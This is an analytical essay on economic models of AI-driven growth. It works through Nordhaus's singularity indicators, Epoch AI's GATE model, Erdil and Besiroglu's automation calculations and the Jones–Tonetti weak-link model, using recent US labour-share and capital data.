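Nordhaus's theory depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ between capital and labour is above 1, capital that keeps improving can account for a growing share of production. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson described a typical simulation from Nordhaus's paper. The amount of labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and σ between labour and information capital, such as computers and software,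 is 1.25. The capital share rises slowly, and growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate.

A simplified version with one kind of capital shows how this happens:

*capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (effective capital ÷ labour)^(1 − 1/σ)*

With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. Suppose effective capital (capital's quantity times its quality) grows by 10 percent a year and the capital share starts at 40 percent. The share reaches 63 percent after fifty years and 82 percent after a hundred. Because labour is constant, output growth equals the capital share times 10 percent, so it rises from 4 percent a year to 6.3 and then 8.2. If firms also invest part of their growing output in more capital, effective capital grows faster and output growth can exceed 10 percent.

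This theory implies six things to look for before an explosion. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, summarises the results.

| Indicator | Why theory predicts it | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | The input that grows fastest counts for more and more of output | Growth was slowing |
| Rising capital share | Firms spend more on capital and less on labour | Rising about half a point a year, so roughly a century from 100 percent |
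| Falling prices of capital goods | Cheap capital makes it pay to replace workers | Falling fairly slowly, except for computers |
| Rising capital-output ratio | Firms build up capital faster than output grows | Capital was falling slowly relative to output |
| Rising share of information capital | This is the capital that best replaces labour | Rising, but more than a century from dominance |
| Faster wage growth | Each remaining worker has more capital to work with | Growth was slowing |

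Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which in the discussion means not before 2100. Hanson was more critical of the theory, noting that the best estimates for four of the six indicators had the opposite of the predicted sign.

The participants in the discussion disagreed about how much weight to give the paper's conclusion. One accepted it as evidence against an early singularity, and would have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent based on economic arguments of this kind alone. This participant also noted that periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to persist, so about forty years of relative stagnation might alone mean a delay of 20 to 40 years. But the participant thought the paper used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change.

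The "roughly a century" in the table also assumes that the capital share keeps rising at its old rate, which people who expect a capability jump deny. If effective capital in the simplified model doubled every year instead of growing by 10 percent, the capital share would go from 40 to 90 percent in about 19 years. This assumption is extreme because capital includes houses and roads as well as computer chips. But such rapid growth would be easy to detect, because the capital share would rise by more than three percentage points in the first year.

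### The latest US readings

The capital share has risen since Nordhaus wrote. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7 percent of output in US nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The capital share is at most the other 47.3 percent, which includes some taxes as well as profits, interest and rent. The capital share in growth accounts is still closer to 40 percent, partly because they exclude most of those taxes.

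A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also fell to a record low of 49.6 percent in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the trend holds, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which US workers received less than half of national income.

Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global that the labour share in the nonfarm business series averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s. It has since fallen by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and faster lately. The labour share index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell by 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter, or a little under one percentage point of output. Even at that rate, the labour share would take about sixty years to reach zero.

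AI may explain some of the recent fall, but not most of the long-term decline. Scheid gives an average of 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, so much of the drop came before firms used AI widely. GDN Online attributes the decades of decline to weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad, and mentions automation and possibly AI as more recent influences. Profits also vary widely from year to year. At nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a pace that is unlikely to last.

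The capital-output ratio has hardly changed. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) value the country's buildings, equipment and intellectual property at $94.6 trillion in September 2025, about three times annual GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) corrects for prices, so it is more useful for tracking changes over time. In private nonfarm business, capital grew by 2.7 percent in 2025 and output by 2.6 percent, so the ratio rose by about 0.1 percent. The ratio rose by 0.7 percent a year in the 1990s and fell slightly from 2019 to 2025. The building of data centres had therefore barely changed the national ratio by the end of 2025.

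Whether capital has grown faster than output over the long run depends on how statisticians add up different kinds of capital. Nordhaus found that capital fell relative to output, but in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data it rose by 0.4 percent a year relative to output from 1987 to 2025. The Bureau weights each asset by what it would cost to rent for a year. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so their rental cost is high relative to their price, and they count for more than they would in a plain total. The Bureau's measure is therefore better for detecting an AI boom early, and so far it shows very little sign of one.

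Information capital is growing faster than other capital, from a small base. According to the Federal Reserve, intellectual property made up 7.2 percent of US fixed assets at the end of 2022 and 7.9 percent in September 2025. This is only a rough stand-in for Nordhaus's indicator, because it includes films and drug research and leaves out computers, which are counted as equipment. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach half of all capital in about 150 years. If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would take about 50. Three years of data are too few to tell which is the better guess, so a forecast of "more than a century" deserves little confidence.

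Wages show no sign of the predicted acceleration. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. In the simplified model with σ at 1.25, pay should rise four fifths as fast as output per worker. The gap is evidence against the kind of explosion that Nordhaus modelled, in which people and machines remain fairly different and scarce workers become more valuable, but not against one in which AI can replace workers completely, as in Christiano's calculation. In that case, employers would have no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs, so output could explode while wages stayed flat or fell.

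## The GATE model and the argument for explosive growth

In Nordhaus's theory, growth takes many decades to accelerate because machines only partly replace people. If AI could do everything a worker does, growth could accelerate much sooner, as a small change to the growth model in introductory textbooks shows. GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, adds chips, software and investment to this argument and estimates when growth would accelerate.

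### When machines do all the work

The textbook model relates output *Y* to capital *K*, labour *L* and the level of technology *A*:

*Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)*

With α at 0.4, doubling capital while keeping the same workers multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, but it also doubles wear and tear. Unless technology improves or the workforce grows, the economy eventually needs all its savings to replace worn-out machines, and growth stops.

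If machines do all the work, labour drops out and the equation becomes *Y = A × K*. Twice as many machines now produce twice as much. Growth depends on the saving rate *s*, on the value of goods *A* that a dollar of capital produces in a year, and on the share of capital δ that wears out:

*growth of output = s × A − δ*

Suppose a dollar of machines produces $2 of goods a year, people save 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. Machines worth $100 then produce $200 of goods, of which $40 goes into new machines. After $5 of wear, the economy starts the next year with $135 of machines. It grows 35 percent a year without new ideas or extra people.

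The result depends heavily on *A*. US capital is worth about three times annual GDP, so the economy produces about 33 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If the machines that replaced workers produced no more per dollar than that, growth would be 0.2 × 0.33 − 0.05, or less than 2 percent. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce.

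### What an AI worker would cost

How cheap they have to be is something that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out for the United States. In their simplest model, technology stands still and the economy invests in both ordinary capital and AI workers, each of which does as much as an average human worker. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

*cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000*

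To estimate the cost, they assumed software as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That much computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that cost, the condition holds with a saving rate of 20 percent, which is normal for Western countries.

But estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and growth would reach 30 percent only if people saved their entire income. The basic calculation also leaves out depreciation. In GATE, computing hardware loses 30 percent of its capacity a year and other capital loses 6.5 percent. Using those rates in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with a saving rate of 20 percent, changes the result a great deal.

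| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year without depreciation | Growth per year with GATE's depreciation rates |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 65 percent | 43 percent |
| $15,000 | 30 percent | 9 percent |
| $50,000 | 13 percent | none |
| $150,000 | 6 percent | none |

In the last two rows, chips wear out faster than savings can replace them, so the AI workforce cannot keep growing on its own. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth even if all capital depreciated by 30 percent a year. They also cite hardware prices halving about every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker from $50,000 to about $3,000 in a decade. Growth within ten years depends heavily on whether capable AI arrives at the start of that decline or near the end.

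The argument for explosive growth predates the current AI boom. Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that machine intelligence could raise growth from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, then about 40 percent a year. In 2018, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that tasks which resist automation could keep growth modest even when machines do nearly everything else. In a 2021 review, Tom Davidson estimated a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, though neither their estimate nor the earlier figures are forecasts for the next ten years.

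Not every growth model produces explosive growth once AI replaces workers. RAND compared a scenario in which AI only assists people with one in which it works autonomously and can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second scenario, a figure RAND described as an upper bound. That increase would be enough for a slower transformative path but not for a fast one.

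### Research as a second loop

Better ideas raise the output of every machine at once, and some of the extra output can pay for more research. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu combined these effects in a condition for accelerating growth:

*λ/φ + β > 1*

Here β is the exponent on capital in the production function, λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that λ/φ is about 0.32. Doubling research spending therefore raises the level of technology by about 25 percent in the long run.

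If AI automates research while people still produce the goods, β stays near 0.4 and the sum is 0.72. Doubling both capital and research then multiplies output by only 1.65, which is too little to double them again as quickly, so growth stops accelerating. If machines also produce the goods, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling now multiplies output by 2.5, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and in the equations the growth rate rises without limit. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation similarly found that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

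A similar feedback loop may have sped up growth in the past. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. Growth accelerated over the centuries until around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce, because their owners can use extra output to build more of them.

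Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a surge in output that needs neither full automation nor faster research. Suppose AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost, people move to the remaining 10 percent, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Output then rises a hundredfold. That growth would be explosive only if the rise took less than about 17 years, and the hundredfold figure assumes nearly unlimited AI labour. If AI supplied just nine times as much labour as people do, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because nobody knows how many tasks would remain.

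### What GATE adds

*GATE* (2025) starts one step earlier, with investment in AI. Its compute module turns that investment into chips, better chip designs and better software. "Effective compute" is the number of operations the chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The automation module divides effective compute between training new models and running existing ones. The production module then combines AI workers, human workers and ordinary capital to produce world output, part of which funds the next round of investment in AI.

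In GATE, larger training runs let AI do more tasks. The biggest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By default, the model requires 10^36.5 operations to automate every task, about 60 billion times as many. On a logarithmic scale, automation begins to rise a little before the halfway point between those two figures, and each further tenfold increase in operations adds an equal share of tasks.

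The cost of running the models varies widely by task. Replacing one worker for a year on the easiest task takes 10¹⁵ operations, which requires a tenth of a cent's worth of hardware at 2025 efficiency. The hardest task takes 10²⁴ operations, or about $1 million worth of hardware. GATE relies on better chips and software to lower that cost.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default simulation, AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025 and the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027. Annual growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it exceeds 30 percent when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of them. Epoch AI's announcement of the model puts growth at 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent over the whole period of automation, which lasts roughly a decade.

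Potlogea and Ho consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the model's investment figure shows why. Epoch AI put world spending on AI computing at about $200 billion for 2024, and AI investment in the model is more than a hundred times as high a year later. Actual investment came nowhere near that. Investment is so high in GATE because a single planner makes all the decisions and knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains by spending a quarter of world output to replace them sooner.

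Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that real investors may see obstacles that the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Either way, the gap casts more doubt on GATE's predicted timing than on its mechanism, because slower investment delays automation without changing automation's effect on growth.

Three optional settings make the simulation less extreme. One reduces the benefit that investors expect from research, another makes them unsure how much AI can automate, and the third prevents workers from moving out of automated tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Growth also usually still accelerates greatly when the remaining human tasks are made a tighter bottleneck.

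The timing depends much more on the training requirement and on investment. Epoch AI's documentation of GATE puts the current trend at five tenfold increases in training compute per decade. Full automation needs roughly 11 such increases, but allowing models to run for longer on hard tasks can replace 2.5 of them. At the trend rate, the remaining 8.5 or so would take about 17 years, which is longer than the ten-year window. Epoch AI's range for the training requirement is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, which corresponds to about 10 to 26 years at the same rate. The central figure comes from a 2020 estimate based partly on the human brain and on evolution, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

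GATE leaves out some things that would speed up growth. In the model, technology outside AI never improves, so the second loop operates only in chips and software. GATE also omits robots, competition between firms and most of what determines which goods people want, so it cannot be used to answer demand-side objections such as those of the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas.

### An explosion despite bottlenecks

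The 0.32 figure for λ/φ is an average for the whole US economy, and returns to research have been much higher in computing. GATE's default for hardware is 5.2, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research spending has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

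A made-up example shows why the links between fields matter. Suppose each doubling of software quality leads to 0.7 of a further doubling in software and 0.4 of a doubling in chips, while each doubling in chips leads to 0.7 of a further doubling in chips and 0.4 of a doubling in software. Software alone would slow down, because each round of progress would be only 0.7 times the size of the last. If both fields double, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 doublings in the next round, so progress accelerates.

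In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite in the equations within six years. Tasks that still need people do not prevent this if AI takes them over fast enough. The six years are counted from when AI has automated software research, not from today. The simulation is also simple, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the equivalent condition in its own model as future work.

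Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asked whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In this model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Improving only one has a limited effect. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises total research to only about six times what the human researchers could do alone. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same chips are spread across more tasks.

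Tadepalli measured the returns to research for both capability and efficiency, meaning the number of times each doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both margins of error extend well below 1, and software progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ tenfold, which accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other sources combined.

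Even a self-sustaining acceleration in software progress could take more than ten years to become an explosion. If cumulative research is at first growing fast enough to double in a year, then by Tadepalli's equation, returns of 1.07, the central estimate, would take about 21 years to produce infinite progress, compared with less than 18 months for returns of 2.

The research organisation Forethought had separately estimated a chance of about 50 percent that software progress alone could sustain acceleration, 65 percent that better chip technology alone could, and 80 percent that producing more chips alone could. This ordering explains much of the difference between Tadepalli's result and that of Davidson and colleagues, who allow progress outside software and let higher output fund it. Producing more chips is the most likely of the three to sustain acceleration, but it is also among the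 slowest because it requires building factories.

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out what experiments and training need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on computing power and data among the things that could slow software progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the time it takes to develop each model. Once research is fast enough, this development time determines the speed of progress, because a discovery cannot speed up later work until a new system includes it. If improvements spread between companies, the industry as a whole can still accelerate even when no single company would on its own.

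### Chips, power, robots and construction

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), it found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown even faster, largely because of newer chips, but expected that growth to slow.

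Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the world's 3.6 billion human workers in about four years, or about eight if each AI worker needed thirty times as much computing power as they assumed. A shortage of chips alone is therefore unlikely to delay a growth explosion beyond ten years if production keeps growing at this rate.

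With the price of computing halving every 2.5 years, sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth in computing would require spending to rise about 1.9-fold a year. Spending would grow from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $5 trillion in 2029. Investors would pay that much only if AI was already earning a great deal, which depends on the slower process of getting firms to use it.

New chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, based on 635 projects between 1990 and 2020. GATE accounts for this delay by making rapid expansion steeply more expensive. In its formula, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists raises the price per chip to ten times normal, and adding twice as much raises it to 39 times normal. GATE therefore already includes the chip scarcity that a critic might raise as an objection. Training may reach a limit sooner, because the GATE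 paper cites work suggesting that moving data between chips severely limits training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Better software would then have to supply most of the remaining increase to 10^36.5.

GATE puts much looser limits on everything else that has to be built. Its formula for ordinary capital implies that a world expanding its buildings, machines and power stations by 30 percent a year would pay only about 18 percent more than normal for them. GATE has no separate limit on electricity for AI, although such a limit could change both the timing and the extent of AI's use, according to the GATE paper. The model's limit on waste heat from computing is billions of times above current use and would not matter for decades.

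A larger gap is that GATE assumes software can replace people in every task, including those that would need a robot, such as bathing a patient or laying bricks. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would rise from $15,000 to $115,000, and growth in their model without depreciation would fall from 30 percent to about 7 percent a year. If only a third needed one, growth would be about 13 percent. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, but the factories and supply chains for billions of them do not exist yet.

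Governments could also delay explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because the gains would be so large that countries and companies would evade or abandon the rules. They point out that Britain failed to stop its technology from spreading, even though it banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. This example is less reassuring for a ten-year forecast, because a rule that hospitals evade or courts overturn only after a decade would still have prevented explosive growth during that decade.

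### The assumption a critic has to reject

Cheap AI workers could make growth explosive without any new ideas, so the research loop is not the best target for a critic. Growth in GATE exceeds 20 percent a year even while people still do 70 percent of tasks, so it is also not enough to object that people will keep some tasks. That result depends on how much the tasks people still do limit the automated ones, which is the subject of weak-link models.

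The most questionable assumption is that a complete substitute for a worker, including the robot, the building and the power supply, will be cheap and quick to produce within the decade. GATE may understate the difficulty because it lets plentiful AI labour make up for scarce physical capital. Suppose ordinary capital grew no faster than 10 percent a year, about as fast as China's economy in its best decades. Output could still grow 30 percent a year in GATE's production function if the combined workforce of people and AI grew by 41 percent. If each extra unit of output instead needed its own share of floor space, machinery and electricity, output could grow only 10 percent a year, however many AI workers there were.

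## The Jones–Tonetti model and the argument for slow acceleration

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023, up from 33 percent in 1950. Economic growth did not speed up over that period. They attribute the steady growth to weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. They expect AI to make growth accelerate, perhaps without limit, but only over decades.

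### Why scarce tasks limit output

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that economies tend to shift from industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, toward services whose productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose 100 workers produce food and nursing care, each worker makes one unit of either per year, and people always want the two in equal amounts. The economy then makes 50 units of each. If farm workers become ten times as productive, farms need only about 9 workers, the other 91 become nurses, and output rises by 82 percent, to about 91 units of each. If food then needed no labour at all, output could rise only to 100 units of each, because all 100 workers would be nurses.

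Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treated automation as the cause of Baumol's pattern. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but growth stays steady and capital's share of income levels off at around a third, because whatever machines make keeps getting cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is below 1, growth in this kind of model explodes only when machines take over every task. If σ is exactly 1, automating a large enough fraction of tasks is sufficient.

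Jones and Tonetti use the same structure. Leaving aside differences in the importance of tasks, total output *Y* depends on the output of each task like this:

*Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ − 1))*

With two tasks and σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1 / (1/*Y₁* + 1/*Y₂*). If a hospital produces 2 units each of charting and patient bathing, its total output is 1. If AI makes charting unlimited, 1/*Y₁* falls to zero and the total rises to 2, which is the output of bathing. For any σ below 1, the total cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task.

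Within each task, a firm uses people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A machine can therefore completely replace a nurse at charting, but extra charting does little to make up for a patient's missed bath. Research has weak links too. In an example from Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

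### Unlimited output from part of the economy

The model gives a simple formula for what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let *s* be the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. In a competitive economy, that share equals the tasks' share of the sum inside the brackets above. When their output becomes infinite, their part of the sum falls to zero, because the exponent is negative, and a fraction 1 − *s* of the old sum remains. Raising that fraction to the outer power gives

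*new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*

The table shows this ratio for three shares of GDP.

| σ | Software, 2 percent of GDP | Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 95 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would thus make the economy about 2 percent bigger at σ = 0.5, and less than 1 percent bigger at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. For cognitive work, they assume that half of what workers earn pays for tasks a person could do remotely at a computer. Automating all of these tasks perfectly would raise GDP by 18 or 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. These gains are one-off, but if the 50 percent gain arrived evenly over a decade, it would add about four percentage points a year to growth.

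A newer version of the calculation gives a lower estimate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a gain of 19 percent from automating cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that people whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. In the example of food and nursing, most of the gain came from farm workers becoming nurses. Suppose the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there. With capital unchanged, the same model then gives a gain of 48 percent at σ = 0.3, instead of 19 percent, and of 100 percent at σ = 0.5. Few accountants could become electricians within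 a year, so the lower figures are closer to the short-run effect. Over ten years, though, many people would change occupation, so the often-quoted 18 percent is probably too low.

### Seventy years of automation

To go beyond one-off gains, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the past. Official statistics don't measure this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950, still exist today and can be done by a person. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines in the private business sector took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

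The accounting also needs an assumption about which tasks are automated first. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Firms would then start by automating tasks where human labour is slow and expensive.

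With these two ingredients, they split TFP growth into two parts:

*TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)*

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, it works out to at most −0.1 percent a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each was doing.

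Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. If an AI system and a nurse can each chart a patient's vital signs for $10, the hospital saves nothing at first. It gains later, as the AI becomes cheaper than the nurse. This is another reason adoption could rise well before productivity does. But a new model that was suddenly far cheaper than the nurse would bring an immediate gain.

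Jones and Tonetti then estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines doing the same third of the tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent to almost nothing, and improving them further would hardly have raised TFP. If machines had instead stopped taking over new tasks in 1987, TFP growth would have been 50 percent lower in retail and software, 57 percent lower in car manufacturing, and 20 percent lower in computers.

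The 87 percent figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half as high, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The calculation then no longer shows that automation mattered much. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The figure also depends on the choice of σ, since the share of growth lost is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100 percent would mean that productivity fell.

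### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, which is itself partly automated. They call this a flywheel. In the model, ideas also get harder to find, at about the rate Erdil and Besiroglu used for the whole US economy.

Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

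| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine improvement minus human improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7 percent | 4 percent |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | 6.1 percent in 2030, 9.6 percent in 2040 |
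| Income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2 percent growth | 3 percent higher | 2.4 times as high |

In the first simulation, growth rises by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point within ten years, which nobody could detect because growth varies far more than that from one year to the next. Jones and Tonetti also compared a version in which machines eventually take over every task, one in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and one in between. The three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years. In the version they presented in February 2026, full automation led to infinite income only after about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of the talk by Balsinde (2026).

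The second simulation does explode. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, but that is still about forty years after the simulation begins. Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the flywheel, which the model measures with a number Φ:

*Φ ≈ (human improvement + x / (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output*

Here *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. With the computer numbers, Φ is (0.5 + 4/0.7) ÷ 3, or about 2. With the private business numbers, Φ is about 1 (0.95 when calculated exactly), so growth approaches a ceiling of 19 percent a year, though extremely slowly.

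In the one-equation approximation that Jones and Tonetti use to explain the timing, a Φ of 2 means that each doubling of output takes about half as long as the one before. A four-year doubling would be followed by one of about two years and then one of about one year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though it ends in infinite output.

Both simulations start in 2020, but US income per person has not grown by 4 to 6 percent a year since then, so the dates in the second simulation are misleading. If the same acceleration began in 2026, growth would pass 6 percent around 2036, when income per person would be about two thirds higher than today, compared with 22 percent higher at the usual 2 percent a year. That would be the start of a slower transformative path, and it would be easy to see in the statistics well before 2036.

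### How firm the evidence on σ is

No one has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. They cite a review of many such studies that argues for a mean of 0.3, and two more recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because firms respond to expensive labour partly by giving more tasks to machines. This makes capital and labour look like better substitutes for each other than tasks are.

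A value of 0.3 is therefore reasonable, but so is 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti used as their main assumption in slides from January 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that a later draft uses 0.2. Raising the value from 0.2 to 0.5 in the formula for cognitive work increases the gain from 11 to 50 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of US business income that pays for computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised the share, so the fall supports a σ below 1, but it does little to narrow down its value. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in what computers produce relative to the rest of the economy would cut their share to a tenth if computers kept doing the same tasks. Computing power has grown far more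 than tenfold since 2000 and the share fell by less than a third, so either computers took on many new tasks or σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti think.

The simulations are less sensitive to σ than the one-off formula is. The January version of the first simulation, with σ at 0.5, put output 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. The March version, with σ at 0.3, puts output 3 percent above trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show the second simulation reaching 13 percent growth in 2040, up from 9.6 percent in the March version. If the model already used the lower σ by then, other changes to it must have had a larger effect than the change in σ. The model would still produce slow acceleration if σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3.

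### Redesigning work around a weak link

The model has a fixed list of tasks, and firms can change the procedure they use for a task but can never drop the task. For example, Jones and Tonetti treat tilling soil by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor as three procedures for the same task.

Real firms often drop tasks. A shop that sells only online needs no cashiers, and a hospital that can safely send patients home two days earlier has fewer patients to bathe. ChatGPT's instructions excluded any task that did not exist both in 1950 and today, so the historical automation rate leaves out work that firms eliminated, as well as new kinds of work that may have created weak links. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of the model with new products and new tasks and found that many of the predictions stayed the same, but they left that version for future research.

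Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together. But if bathing patients becomes the scarcest task in a hospital, its cost will rise, and so will the reward for inventing a machine that can do it. This is a good objection to the model's equations but a weaker one to its forecasts, because the same incentive existed throughout the period in which machines took over only 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

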